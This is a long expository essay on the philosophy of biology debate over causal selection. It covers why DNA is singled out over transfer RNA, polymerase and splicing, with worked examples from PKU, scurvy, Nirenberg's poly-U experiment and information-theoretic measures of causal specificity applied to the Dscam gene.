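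Weber can make the argument without mentioning functions. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* quotes the relevant reason, which Francis Crick gave in 1968. Crick thought almost any change to the genetic code would be lethal or very strongly selected against, because the code affects so many highly evolved proteins at once. A mutation in one gene typically affects one protein or a few. One can check this difference in the number of proteins affected without first deciding which molecules are machinery.

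### Purpose in causal explanation

Weber concedes that, on his view, causal explanations in biology are in some significant cases "infected by teleology", meaning that the changes biologists care about are often ones that matter to how an organism functions. In a note he admits to "a whiff of Aristotelianism", though he rejects Aristotle's contrast between what exists by nature and what people make.

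Many philosophers would find this unwelcome because they hope to explain functions in terms of causes, and their project may be circular if causal explanation also depends on functions. But Weber's conditions affect only which causes biologists select. Whether transfer RNA is a cause of a protein's sequence still depends on what would happen under an intervention, and Weber agrees that it is one. So a philosopher could first explain functions in terms of causes and then use functions to select among causes.

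Franklin-Hall tries to avoid normality altogether. She prefers to survey a large range of alternatives rather than privilege one that people call "normal" on subjective grounds. In her treatment of the factory fire, oxygen is relevant because it could easily have been absent, not because it is abnormal there. Weber's conditions are less subjective than her remark might suggest, since whether mutation can produce a change and whether a cell survives it are questions of fact. But his reason for choosing those two conditions depends on what biologists want to explain. Farrell argues that such aims partly depend on the causes that existing research is good at finding. If she is right, decades of successful work on genes may have helped to make Weber's conditions seem like the natural choice.

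### Transfer RNAs from the laboratory

The most direct published reply to Weber concerns transfer RNA, the molecule he wanted to exclude. In *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, the philosopher Janella Baxter describes work by Peter Schultz's laboratory, which engineered a new transfer RNA and a matching enzyme in 2000. The pair works alongside the cell's own transfer RNAs and enzymes, and delivers an artificial amino acid when the ribosome reaches a certain stop codon. By writing that codon into a gene, researchers can insert the artificial amino acid at almost any point in a protein. The method works in living bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. Different engineered transfer RNAs carry different amino acids, so explaining why a protein contains one artificial amino acid rather than another requires citing the transfer RNA.

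These cells survive, but no natural process is likely to produce the change on any meaningful timescale. By Weber's first condition, the change should be irrelevant to biology. Yet biologists use the method to study natural proteins as well as to make drugs. For instance, some artificial amino acids have distinctive resonance frequencies, which researchers can detect to follow how a protein changes shape. Baxter concludes that biologists care about fine control over living processes however they achieve it, and that what counts as relevant differs between research programmes.

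The experiments with artificial amino acids are a good counterexample to the claim that biologists care only about biologically normal changes, but a weaker objection to ranking DNA above transfer RNA in causal specificity. The transfer RNA determines which artificial amino acid goes in, but the gene determines where it goes and the rest of the sequence. Transfer RNAs would match DNA only if experimenters reloaded them at every step, which nobody does in these experiments.

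In *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing*, Baxter also objects to the last step of Weber's procedure. Biologists often disable a gene to find out what goes wrong without it. She argues that neither specificity nor actual difference making explains why they single out genes in these studies. The gene is treated as a switch, either working or disabled, however many sequences it could have had.

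### Possibility by degrees

Weber came to regard biological normality as "a difficult concept" and looked for a clearer one. In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* (2017), he replaces the division between normal and abnormal changes with degrees of biological possibility. The idea goes back to Daniel Dennett, who imagined a library of every genome one could write with the letters A, C, G and T. For Dennett, an organism is biologically possible relative to an existing genome if its own genome is accessible from that one.

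Maximilian Huber later made "accessible" more precise by counting edits. The distance between two sequences is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, so GGCTTC is two edits from AACTTC. The fewer edits a genome requires, the more possible it is. In the three-codon example, replacing histidine with glutamine takes one edit, from CAC to CAA. Replacing histidine with tryptophan, whose only codon is UGG, takes three.

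Weber then compares how hard it is to get the same result by different routes. Two mutations can be enough to change two amino acids in a long protein. With transfer RNAs it takes at least four interventions, because one has to restore the usual transfer RNAs after each change so that the ribosome reads the rest of the messenger normally. Each intervention is also harder, since one must replace all the transfer RNAs of that kind in the cell or catch the right molecule just before it reaches the ribosome. Splicing could produce more proteins than it does if something altered the signals that guide it between one cut and the next, but Weber thinks this would be similarly hard. He therefore concludes that DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific causes at a distance of two mutations, where he estimates that millions of variants are within reach.

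This version no longer needs a special exception for lethal mutations, because a lethal sequence can be only one edit away. As Weber acknowledges, it also brings back something like Lewis's restriction to nearby changes, so he must answer his own earlier question about why small changes should matter. His partial answer is that populations can easily undergo a couple of point mutations within a few generations, so the sequences a few edits away are roughly the ones evolution can soon produce.

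The measure still depends on how one weights each edit. Huber's theory covers only DNA sequences, and Weber assumes that someone could extend it to transfer RNAs and splicing. He allows that one might instead weight an edit by the energy it takes or by its effect on fitness, which could give different rankings. *How Biological Technology* points out that the genes for fluorescent proteins that biologists put into mice and worms often differ from the natural versions by more than two amino acids. Such a gene may be very far from anything in a mouse's genome by Huber's measure, even though a biologist can insert it with standard techniques.

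## Whether the choice of cause rests on facts or on interests

Waters's account needs a population, and Weber's needs a standard for which changes matter to biology. People supply both, so a sceptic can say that interests still determine which cause is singled out. Nobody in the debate denies that interests influence which questions researchers ask. A geneticist studying eye colour will find different genes from one studying wings, but the choice of cause can still rest on facts in each case. The dispute is about whether interests also determine which cause is singled out once the question is fixed.

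### Gannett's case for practical aims

The philosopher Lisa Gannett argued in 1999 that "practical choices determine how cause-condition distinctions are drawn" (quoted by Stegmann). She thinks almost any condition could become "the" cause in suitable social or technological circumstances. The practical concerns she mentions include how well a treatment works and molecular geneticists' professional stake in keeping attention on genes. According to Farrell, Gannett was mainly criticising the habit of treating more and more diseases as genetic. She thought researchers wrongly believed that genes were easier to deal with than environmental causes, whose "perceived unwieldiness" put them off.

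Two diseases support her case. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans cannot, because one of the genes required no longer works. Every case of scurvy therefore depends on both a defective gene and a diet without enough vitamin C. Phenylketonuria (PKU) similarly depends on a defective gene and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine, which people with the disease cannot break down properly. Doctors treat both diseases through the diet, yet they call scurvy a dietary disease and PKU a genetic one. The difference in labels may therefore seem to come from the history of medicine and not from the diseases.

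However, scurvy and PKU differ factually in which of their causes varies among people. Practically all humans lack the working gene for making vitamin C, but their diets vary, so diet accounts for who gets scurvy. The gene accounts for who gets PKU, because few people have the mutations and practically everyone eats phenylalanine. Waters's criterion, that the cause should actually vary, therefore gives the usual labels, dietary for scurvy and genetic for PKU, without any mention of treatments or careers.

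Stegmann makes a similar objection about the copying of DNA. If only professional interest mattered, enzymologists could make DNA polymerase "the" cause of a new strand's sequence just because this would help their careers. He finds this implausible. Even an enzymologist would have to credit the template when explaining why one base was added rather than another.

The rules of base pairing pose a further problem because they also affect which base joins the new strand. If thymine paired with thymine instead of adenine, the same template would produce a different strand. Stegmann suggests that biologists treat the rules as background conditions because they stay the same from one position to the next, while the template's bases change. So biologists seem to look for a cause that varies and explains the contrast they are interested in. He allows that this policy might itself serve practical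 interests, but biologists apply it too consistently for it to be a whim.

Ross, in *Causal Control*, adds that Gannett ties the choice of cause too closely to what people can actually manipulate. Doctors cite gene variants as the causes of many diseases even though they cannot change those variants in their patients. They mean that the patient would not have had the disease if the gene had been different, which can be true even if no one can change the gene.

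These objections tell against the view that practical aims alone decide. A more careful sceptic could accept them and ask who chose the population.

### Northcott's objection to Waters

Suppose that a ship's crew and its rats all eat the same biscuit and salt meat. The whole crew gets scurvy, but the rats stay healthy because they can make vitamin C. In the population of sailors and rats on this ship, the gene for making vitamin C varies and diet does not, so the gene is the actual difference maker for scurvy. In a population of sailors from many ships with different stores, diet is the actual difference maker. The actual difference maker depends on which population is considered, even though each sailor's illness is the same in both cases.

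In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, Robert Northcott develops an objection of this kind. He reconstructs Waters's argument in six steps:

1. Once someone has specified an actual difference in a population, the facts settle what the actual difference maker is.
2. To specify an actual difference in a population is merely to specify an effect.
3. Interests help to choose the effect, but this does not make the identity of the cause a matter of interest.
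4. Therefore, the facts settle whether a cause is an actual difference maker.
5. The distinction between actual difference makers and other causes often matches the distinction between "the" cause and background conditions.
6. Therefore, the causal parity thesis is often false.

Northcott accepts every premise except the second. He thinks that choosing a population means choosing an effect and also limiting which values of the *causes* are considered.

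His example is Morgan's flies. By Woodward's standard, the eye-colour gene and a protein needed later in development are both causes of a fly's eye colour. The gene is the actual difference maker only because the chosen population excludes flies without the protein. On a theory like Woodward's, a cause is always a contrast between two values, so anyone who limits the available contrasts partly chooses the cause.

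Waters had anticipated a simpler version of this objection and replied that it "conflates the identification of a cause with the specification of an effect". He holds that our interests determine which effect we consider, but not what causes it.

Waters would reply that the ship case involves two effects, a difference among sailors and a difference between sailors and rats, which unsurprisingly have different causes. Northcott could answer that both are differences in the same variable, scurvy or no scurvy. They differ in which animals are in the group, and therefore in which diets and genes are in it. Northcott seems to be right, so the second premise is false as Waters states it.

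But his conclusion that Waters has not breached the traditional parity thesis at all is too strong. People usually choose a population without knowing which causes vary in it. A ship's doctor who asks why only some of his patients have scurvy has fixed the answer by choosing those patients, but he still has to discover it, and it may not be the cause he hoped to find. The choice of population therefore need not express a preference for one cause over another, though it may when a geneticist breeds flies to differ in only one gene.

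Northcott also says Waters's result is not new, since on any current view, once someone has fixed the range of values to consider, the rest is a matter of fact. That is true, but Waters also proposes a rule for fixing the range, which is to use the values that actually occur in the population. Anyone can apply this rule and get the same answer, whereas Mill and Lewis thought there were no principles worth stating for selecting a cause. Northcott allows that geneticists may be justified in attending only to the gene in a case like Morgan's.

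### Cells and test tubes where nothing varies

A different problem for Waters arises when every product is the same. Weber complained that some cells make only one protein. The cells that develop into red blood cells come close, since they make almost nothing but haemoglobin in their later stages. Haemoglobin contains alpha and beta chains, which come from different genes, so DNA still accounts for one difference. But if a person's two copies of the beta chain gene are identical, all the beta chains have the same amino acid sequence, apart from rare errors. Among these chains the effect does not vary, so it has no actual difference maker, and under Waters's definitions the gene ranks no higher than the polymerase.

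Waters accepts this result. In a passage that Stegmann quotes, he says that biologists who could consider only one protein molecule, or a population of identical ones, would have no basis for saying that DNA determined the sequence and polymerase did not. "The causal distinctiveness of DNA is in the population," he writes. A biologist could widen the population to include people with sickle-cell disease, whose beta chain differs at one position because of one changed base in the gene. DNA is an actual difference maker in that wider population. But it is odd that the gene's role in one person's cells should depend on whether the biologist is also considering someone else's.

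Waters may have conceded more than he needed to, because one could take the *positions* along a single beta chain as the population. Both the amino acid and the messenger RNA codon vary from position to position. Positions with the same codon have the same amino acid, and swapping one codon for another would usually change the amino acid. The messenger RNA is then an actual difference maker even for a single molecule.

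This solution fails if all the positions are the same too, as they were in a 1961 experiment by Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei. They made a cell extract that could still assemble proteins and added poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base was uracil. The extract produced chains consisting only of phenylalanine, which gave biologists the first entry in the genetic code, UUU for phenylalanine. The sequence did not vary between chains or from one position to the next, yet Nirenberg and Matthaei concluded that the RNA "appears to function as a synthetic template or messenger RNA".

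Stegmann thinks that calling something a template, in this field, means that it determines the sequence of the product. If so, the two biologists credited the RNA with determining a sequence even though nothing varied. Other experimenters did the same, including a group that made RNA containing only adenine from DNA containing only thymine in 1963 and called the DNA a template.

One might reply that the biologists went beyond their evidence. Stegmann answers that their reasoning was typical of the field, and that Waters wanted his account to fit how scientists actually explain their results.

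A better reply is based on all the trials in the 1961 paper. Nirenberg and Matthaei also tried RNAs made only of adenine or only of cytosine, and reported no protein from them. Differences in the RNA across these trials accounted for whether a chain appeared, so the RNA was an actual difference maker. Stegmann grants that the two men probably regarded the wider set of trials as decisive.

But the wider set also included trials in which Nirenberg and Matthaei kept the poly-U and varied the amino acid. Only the tube with phenylalanine produced a chain. In those trials the actual difference maker was the amino acid, yet they did not conclude that phenylalanine determined the sequence. On Waters's account, they must have ignored these results when they credited the RNA, but the results were a crucial part of their evidence.

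A defender of Waters could say that the amino acids made a difference only to whether a chain formed, and that biologists who talk of determining a sequence mean its order. That seems right, but it also undermines the appeal to the wider trials, because the other RNAs too made a difference only to whether a chain formed. On these results alone, the RNA and the amino acid look alike, since a chain appeared only when the tube had the right one of each. Nirenberg and Matthaei must have been relying on something more, and part of it was theory. Crick had already published his sequence hypothesis, and they were interpreting their results with a messenger in mind.

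According to Stegmann, when biologists say that a template determines a sequence, they do not mean that DNA is the actual difference maker. He does not deny that it is the actual difference maker in an ordinary bacterium, or that this would be a real difference between DNA and polymerase.

### Stegmann's account: one external cause for each step

Each note a music box plays depends on a peg on a turning cylinder, not on the note before. The automatic loom works the same way with its punched cards. Stegmann calls this external ordering. P causes F, Q causes G and R causes H, and none of the causes P, Q, R is itself a member of the series of effects F, G, H.

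In internal ordering, by contrast, each effect in the series causes the next. Pressing the button of an electric bell closes a circuit, and the closed circuit lets a current flow. Changing a single item shows which structure is present. Removing a peg from the music box removes one note and leaves the rest of the tune the same, while keeping the bell's circuit open prevents the current from flowing.

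When a cell copies DNA, a template with the bases C, T, G produces a new strand with G, A, C. If the third base of the template had been C, the new strand would have been G, A, G, with the first two bases unchanged. The template therefore orders the new strand externally. The growth of actin filaments, which help cells keep their shape, is internally ordered. Each new unit has to fit the one before it, so a unit with an altered surface may stop the whole process.

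Polymerase is also a cause outside the new strand, but it has no series of states to match the series of bases. Stegmann agrees with Woodward that the template is the more specific cause, but he thinks external ordering is a separate feature. Suppose that every variable in the music box and the bell has only two states, and that each state of a cause goes with one state of its effect. The links in the bell would then be as specific as those in the music box, but only the music box would let someone alter one step without changing the later ones.

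This account fits the 1961 experiment well. Each phenylalanine in the chain depended on its own UUU and not on the amino acid before it. If the tenth codon had been UUA, the codon for leucine, only the tenth amino acid would have changed, provided that the extract contained leucine. The supply of phenylalanine affects every position at once. So the RNA determined the order of the amino acids and the phenylalanine did not, even though each made the difference in some of the trials.

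Stegmann also uses external ordering to explain why biologists describe DNA as controlling things and carrying information. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists often compared DNA to punched cards or tape. The Harvard Mark I, an early computer, took each operation from the holes in a paper tape, not from the result of the previous operation. People already thought of such tapes as carrying instructions, and Stegmann suggests that biologists borrowed the language because templates worked in the same way. If he is right, the language reflected a fact about cells, but that fact does not show that DNA has meaning as a sentence does.

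The fact is limited. Stegmann treats external ordering as a matter of degree and thinks that splicing greatly reduces DNA's influence on proteins in cells with nuclei. He also doubts that DNA externally orders development as a whole, since the successive rounds of genes switching one another on and off look more like an internally ordered process. The effect of temperature on the sex of some reptiles also looks more internally ordered. Cold may activate the gene Wt1, which then affects a network of other genes, so the later steps depend on the earlier ones. On this account, neither the genome nor nest temperature controls an animal's development the way a cylinder controls a tune.

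Transfer RNAs could also externally order the amino acids in a protein if the genetic code changed from one step to the next. Stegmann replies that the code stays fixed while a cell makes a protein, and that successive transfer RNAs, unlike the codons of a messenger RNA, do not form a single object. In the first reply he relies, like Weber, on the circumstances in which organisms actually make proteins. He no longer needs variation among the products, but he still needs to say which circumstances count.

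### Ross: aims set the standard, facts decide what meets it

Ross starts from medicine, where doctors widely agree about causes. They say that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and a mutation in the huntingtin gene causes Huntington's disease. If they chose causes arbitrarily, it would be hard to explain why they agree, or why acting on the causes they choose has nearly eradicated some diseases. She argues that doctors want to control disease, and that the facts determine which causes offer the right sort of control.

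She describes the selection of a cause in three steps. The first is to set a contrast, which for a disease is usually between its presence and its absence in a living patient. The second is to keep only the factors that could make the difference between the two. This step excludes oxygen, as it did for the guinea pig's coat, because removing it kills the patient. It also excludes many other factors, because there are few ways to get rid of a disease without harming the patient.

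At the third step, doctors compare how much control the remaining causes offer. Lack of sleep makes people more likely to catch flu, so it passes the second step, but doctors call the flu virus the cause. Ross thinks they prefer the virus partly because all cases of a given flu involve it, whereas many have nothing to do with sleep. Preventing infection is also much more likely to prevent the disease in any one patient, and it works for people with different genes and ways of life. In her example, if vitamin C prevented scurvy only in brown-haired people in Florida, a lack of it would be a much less attractive candidate for the cause.

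Ross calls the first of these considerations specificity, but she means that the same causes are at work in all or most cases of the disease, not that they give fine control. A cause that acts only as a switch, like the huntingtin mutation, can therefore meet her standards very well.

On this view, the choice of cause is pragmatic because it serves a goal, and objective because there are facts about what would achieve the goal. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward takes much the same position about causal judgements in general. People ask different causal questions because they have different goals, but once they specify the question, an answer can be objectively correct or incorrect.

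Ross also uses agreement among scientists as evidence that scientists in general select causes on principle. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. As Gannett might point out, members of a profession may agree because they share an interest, as doctors do in curing people. The success of treatments is better evidence, because shared interests cannot make a treatment work.

Ross herself describes how medicine can also produce agreement by dividing a disease into several. Researchers have found that different combinations of causes produce different cases of Parkinson's disease. Some still look for a common cause, while others propose dividing Parkinson's into several diseases, each with its own causes. The new diseases would then have the neat causes that the old one lacked. Ross concludes that selecting causes is a back-and-forth process and not simply a search for the causes of a fixed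 effect.

### Farrell: available causes also shape the aims

Farrell thinks that scientists' aims and their choice of causes normally influence each other. In a draft from October 2025, she objects that Ross separates the two too sharply. On Ross's view, once scientists have set their aims, their interests have no further influence. Farrell replies that scientists set their aims partly by looking at which causes they already know how to find and control.

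She first tries to show that the causal properties Waters emphasised do not explain which causes biologists cite. In one of her cases, the ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed wood frog tadpoles to diving beetles that eat them. They varied the number of beetles in some trials and the amount of prey the beetles ate in others, each time keeping the other factor constant. As the danger increased in small steps, so did its effect on the tadpoles' body measurements. Predator density is thus a specific, non-genetic cause that actually varied, and the ecologists cited it.

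Her example of the reverse is Huntington's disease. Biologists cite a genetic cause for it even though the gene works only as a switch. She also cites Baxter's point that the fine control Waters and Woodward described can come only from knockdown experiments, which reduce a gene's activity by degrees, and not from experiments that disable the gene completely.

PKU is meant to be the most damaging case. Among people with the disease, the severity of symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine they eat and less regularly with which mutation they have. Diet is therefore the more specific cause, and it actually varies, yet biologists treat PKU as a genetic disease.

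This case is less damaging to Waters than it seems, because it conflates two questions. The mutation explains why one child has PKU and another, on a similar diet, does not. Diet may explain why one child with PKU is more seriously ill than another. The label "genetic disease" refers to the cause of the first difference, and Waters's criterion also identifies the mutation as that cause. PKU would count against him only if biologists cited the gene to explain differences in severity, and their reliance on diet in treatment suggests that they often do not. Ross uses PKU as an example of a disease that doctors explain by citing both the gene and the diet.

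The tadpoles, too, are a counterexample only to the claim that specific causes are always genetic, and Waters did not claim that. But Farrell is right that Waters hoped to explain why so much research centres on DNA, so it matters how often genes are the specific causes of the traits biologists study.

Her own explanation is that successful research leads to more research of the same kind. Biologists learned to use the pairing of bases in DNA and RNA, built tools around it, and then asked the questions those tools could answer. She cites Helen Longino, who found that scientists studying human behaviour mostly take up the work of others who share their approach. A behavioural geneticist and a sociologist may both say they want to explain aggression, but each already aims to explain it by a particular kind of cause.

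Farrell also draws a conclusion about philosophers such as Waters and Franklin-Hall, who look for the principles of causal selection by examining successful explanations in biology. If genetics has received more attention and better tools than its rivals, their sample contains too many genetic explanations, because, as Farrell says, philosophers cannot examine successful explanations that we do not have. Finding that the causes in this sample are often specific would not show that specificity makes explanations better.

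Of her two conclusions, the worry about the sample is the more serious for Ross. A hospital with an excellent X-ray machine may come to specialise in broken bones, but the machine does not affect whether a patient's arm is broken. Ross could accept that the tools of genetics can similarly influence what biologists ask without influencing which answers are true. But anyone who used the hospital's records to estimate how often people break bones would get too high a figure. Anyone who argues from what biologists usually cite to what they ought to cite faces the same sampling problem.

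### What evidence from practice could decide

The positions are now closer than the contrast between facts and interests suggests. Waters and Ross accept that interests choose the effect or the goal. Northcott accepts that the facts settle the rest once the population is fixed. Farrell says she has not shown that biologists' preference for genetic causes is capricious or unjustified. Her 2023 draft made a stronger claim, that the success of genetics explains why philosophers value specificity and not the other way round, but even there she thought nobody had to go as far as Gannett.

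Philosophers still disagree about why biologists cite genes so often. Testing their rival explanations would require a case in which these predict different things. Some water fleas change their body shape when predators are near, and because water fleas can reproduce without sex, a biologist can raise a population in which every animal has practically the same genes. Suppose a laboratory with all the tools of genetics studies such a population. If the researchers cite the predators to explain why the animals differ, they are following the actual variation and not their tools. If they still cite genes for those differences, Gannett and Farrell have the better explanation.

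History could provide a similar test. Reading DNA has become much cheaper in recent decades, while the causes of most traits have presumably stayed much the same. A historian could look for traits that biologists began to call genetic when the tools improved, without new evidence about which causes varied or how finely they controlled the trait. Such cases would support Gannett, but they would be hard to identify because better tools also produce new evidence.

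A more direct method would be to ask biologists. Woodward reviews similar experiments in which psychologists asked ordinary people about everyday events. When an effect needs two causes together, people tend to pick the less usual one, such as lightning rather than dry leaves as the cause of a fire, but when either cause would have been enough, they tend to pick the more usual one. These patterns are regular enough to refute the claim that people choose at random. But Woodward deliberately leaves science aside, and people's judgments about fires may not predict biologists' judgments about proteins.

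Researchers could describe to biologists two imaginary cells that differ only in whether they make one protein or many, and ask what determines the sequences. Waters's account predicts that the biologists will credit DNA over polymerase only in the cell that makes many proteins, while Stegmann's predicts that they will do so in both. The experiments of the 1960s suggest that Stegmann is right. To test Gannett's view, the descriptions could instead vary only how easily a researcher can manipulate each cause.

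Even a clear result would not settle which cause biologists *should* cite. In Woodward's example, malnutrition does not kill by itself, but any of many infections will kill a malnourished person. When someone dies this way, he expects the death certificate to name the infection. But feeding people properly would protect them from all of these infections, while preventing one infection would leave them exposed to the rest. If the aim is to prevent deaths, Woodward thinks there is a good case for doctors to name malnutrition instead.

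## How much each cause specifies: DNA and splicing measured in bits

Waters and Weber both used rough counting to rank DNA above splicing agents as a cause of protein sequences. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) instead measured specificity in bits, and found cases in which splicing scores at least as high as DNA. Stotz, who had criticised Waters's account nine years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

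### Entropy and mutual information

The measure comes from Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of a variable is the amount of uncertainty about its value. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely DNA sequences have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify which one a cell has. In general, N equally likely values have an entropy of log₂ N bits, so doubling the number of values adds one bit. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because a guess of heads is nearly always right.

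Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the value of another. On its own it does not separate causes from correlates, because a barometer reading carries information about storms. Griffiths and colleagues therefore consider only values that an intervention has set. If Ĉ stands for a cause set in this way and E for the effect, then

specificity = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

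The first term is the uncertainty about the effect before anyone sets the cause, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't reduce uncertainty about the weather, so the barometer scores 0.

The formula also settles a comparison that Woodward left open, between a radio dial with 100 positions for 50 stations and one with ten positions for ten stations. If all positions are equally likely and each of the 50 stations has two positions, the first dial scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The second scores about 3.3 bits, even though its mapping is one-to-one.

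### Four DNA sequences and a polymerase

In Griffiths and colleagues' simplest example, a cell has one of four equally likely DNA sequences, each of which yields a different RNA. The cell makes RNA only if polymerase is present, which has probability p. The five possible outcomes are the four RNAs, each with probability p/4, and no RNA, with probability 1 − p.

The uncertainty about the outcome has two parts. The first is whether the cell makes any RNA. This uncertainty is H(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The second is which RNA the cell makes. This uncertainty is 2 bits, but it arises only in the fraction p of cases where the cell makes RNA. The total is H(p) + 2p bits.

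If an experimenter sets the DNA sequence, she still does not know whether polymerase is present, so H(p) bits of uncertainty remain and the DNA carries 2p bits. If she sets the polymerase instead, she still does not know which sequence the cell has, so 2p bits of uncertainty remain and the polymerase carries H(p) bits.

| Probability that polymerase is present | DNA | Polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 bits | 0.47 bits |
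| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 1.98 bits | 0.08 bits |

The apparent support for parity at p = 0.5, where DNA and polymerase are equally specific, depends on a cell that lacks polymerase half the time and has only four possible DNA sequences. With 1,000 sequences and the same p, the specificity of DNA would be about 5 bits and that of polymerase 1 bit. Living cells are rarely without polymerase, so the bottom row is the realistic one.

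The example does show, more generally, that a cause has no definite specificity until someone assigns probabilities to its different states. Griffiths and colleagues consider this one of their main results. The score for DNA also depends on how probable the polymerase's states are, because the sequence makes no difference to a cell that cannot transcribe it.

### Three ranges of variation

One therefore has to decide which states of a cause to count. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish three ranges, each of which they connect with one side of the earlier debate:

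- *Actual variation* covers the states that occur in some population, as in Waters's account.
- *All possible variation* covers every state the cause could take, usually treated as equally likely, as in Woodward's.
- *Biologically relevant variation* covers the possible states that matter to biology. For Weber, these are the states that biologically normal interventions could produce, meaning changes that could arise naturally and that the organism could survive.

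The result depends heavily on which gene sequences are counted. If a population of flies has two equally common variants of a gene, the gene's actual variation is 1 bit. Counting all possible sequences of the same length may give thousands of bits. Counting only the sequences that a few mutations could produce gives a figure in between.

Even when one counts only actual variation, DNA can specify far more than splicing does. In the imaginary cell that transcribes 1,000 genes and has a splicing agent that is either present or absent, DNA carries about 10 bits and the agent 1 bit if all 2,000 RNAs are equally common. Griffiths and colleagues looked for real cases in which splicing specifies more than DNA.

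Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (2017), objects that the first range does not quite match what Waters meant. On Weber's reading, a cause has to vary in the population, but states absent from that population can still add to its specificity. Counting those states would raise DNA's score in many populations, but not in one where the DNA does not vary.

### A fly gene with 38,016 products

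The best-known case of this kind is the fruit fly gene *Dscam*, whose protein sits on the surface of neurons. According to The Scientist, researchers suggested that its many variants help each neuron tell itself apart from others. The gene's transcript has four clusters of alternative exons, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 alternatives, and the splicing machinery picks one from each. The review *Dscam and DSCAM* notes that each functional messenger RNA contains only one of the 48 alternatives for exon 6. The gene therefore has 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 possible products.

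Griffiths and colleagues took the neurons in a fly's brain as their population. These neurons all have the same *Dscam* gene, so DNA carries 0 bits about which product a neuron makes. Splicing carries log₂ 38,016 ≈ 15.2 bits.

The two human relatives of *Dscam* have far fewer splice variants, only three each, which gives 1.6 bits for splicing and 1 bit for DNA. A third comparison uses a constructed class of 100 genes for cell adhesion molecules with 150 variants each, which gives 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 for DNA. That result follows directly from the numbers chosen, and a class of 150 genes with 100 variants each would reverse it.

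All these figures assume that the variants are equally common. Weber points out that this assumption fits badly with a measure of actual variation, because some variants are surely much more abundant than others. Griffiths and colleagues say they lacked data on the real frequencies. The available data suggest that using real frequencies could greatly lower the figure for a single cell. One kind of photoreceptor cell in the fly's eye makes only 15 to 50 variants, so splicing could carry at most 3.9 to 5.6 bits among the *Dscam* RNAs of one such cell. That would still be more than DNA, which would carry none.

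The figure of 15.2 bits also assumes that the state of the splicing machinery determines the product. InteractiveFly, summarising research from 2019, says that biologists do not understand how the machinery chooses a particular exon. If the choice is partly random, splicing carries less than 15.2 bits. If, for example, each state of the machinery left four products equally likely, setting the state would leave 2 bits of uncertainty, and the machinery's specificity would fall to 13.2 bits. Defining the state of the machinery as whichever exons it joins would avoid the problem, but it would describe the effect a second time instead of identifying a cause.

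Despite his objections, Weber later accepted that Griffiths and colleagues had made a convincing case about actual variation. In many real populations, splicing will be more specific than DNA if one counts only the states that occur there.

### Specificity spread over several factors

Stotz was already arguing for a conclusion like this before there was a measure of causal specificity. In *2001 and all that*, Stotz (2006) holds that the causal specificity for a gene product's sequence is distributed over the coding sequence and other molecules. She describes three ways this happens, which she calls the activation, selection and creation of sequences.

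In activation, proteins and signals from outside the cell determine which stretches of DNA the cell transcribes. In selection, they determine which parts of a transcript the cell keeps, mainly through splicing. In creation, the cell makes a sequence that its DNA does not contain, most directly by RNA editing. For example, if the cell changes the C at the start of the codon CAC to U, the new codon UAC puts tyrosine into the protein where the gene specified histidine. Stotz reports that the mitochondria of some plants make more than 1,000 such C-to-U changes across all their RNAs, mostly at positions where they alter the amino acid.

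Griffiths and Stotz developed the idea in their book *Genetics and Philosophy* (2013). If information is the precise determination of sequence, as Crick said, then the factors that regulate and process RNA contain some of it too.

The number of edits does not by itself show how specific editing is, because the measure in bits depends on how much the editing varies. An edit that a cell always makes carries no bits, however much it alters the protein. If the mitochondria could make or omit each of 1,000 edits independently, and made each half the time, editing would carry 1,000 bits about their RNAs taken together.

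Stotz also emphasises that regulatory molecules act in combinations. Ten molecules that can each be present or absent have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a fairly small set can select among many products. But it may not be possible to divide the resulting specificity among the molecules. Suppose that a cell includes an exon only when exactly one of two molecules is present, and that each is independently present half the time. Setting one molecule leaves the exon's inclusion as uncertain as before, so each carries 0 bits alone, but setting both removes the uncertainty, so together they carry 1 bit. Lewontin had said much the same about genes and environments, arguing that when causes interact, their effect can't be divided into separate shares.

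Comparing DNA with splicing already involves adding up the contributions of many parts. A single base can carry at most 2 bits, and DNA scores high because a gene has hundreds or thousands of bases. *Dscam*'s 15.2 bits are also a sum, of about 3.6, 5.6, 5.0 and 1.0 bits for its four clusters of exons. If a different protein controlled each cluster, no single protein would have more than 5.6 bits. Adding up the parts of a gene or of the splicing machinery is legitimate, but a fair comparison has to do it for both.

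Stotz concludes that the factors regulating gene expression are "on a par with coding information" because the two together specify the product. This does not follow, since causes can specify a product together without contributing equally. In the imaginary cell with 1,000 genes, DNA supplies about 10 bits of specificity and the splicing agent about 1.

### Weber's reply

Weber accepts the measure but thinks Griffiths and colleagues applied it to the wrong range of variation. He thinks that actual variation depends too heavily on the choice of population, and that all possible variation includes transfer RNAs and splicing enzymes that change after every step.

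Weber therefore compares biologically relevant variation, beginning with an upper limit for DNA. A coding sequence of 999 bases, about the average length, specifies 333 amino acids. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are 20³³³ possible proteins of this length, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. He gives the specificity of DNA for these proteins as 1,441.6 bits, though 333 × log₂ 20 is closer to 1,439.2.

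The DNA itself has almost 2,000 bits of possible variation, some of which is lost in the protein because the genetic code is redundant. Weber's figure treats all the proteins as equally likely. If all 61 codons for amino acids were equally likely instead, leucine, with six codons, would turn up more often than methionine, with one, and the total would be about 1,378 bits.

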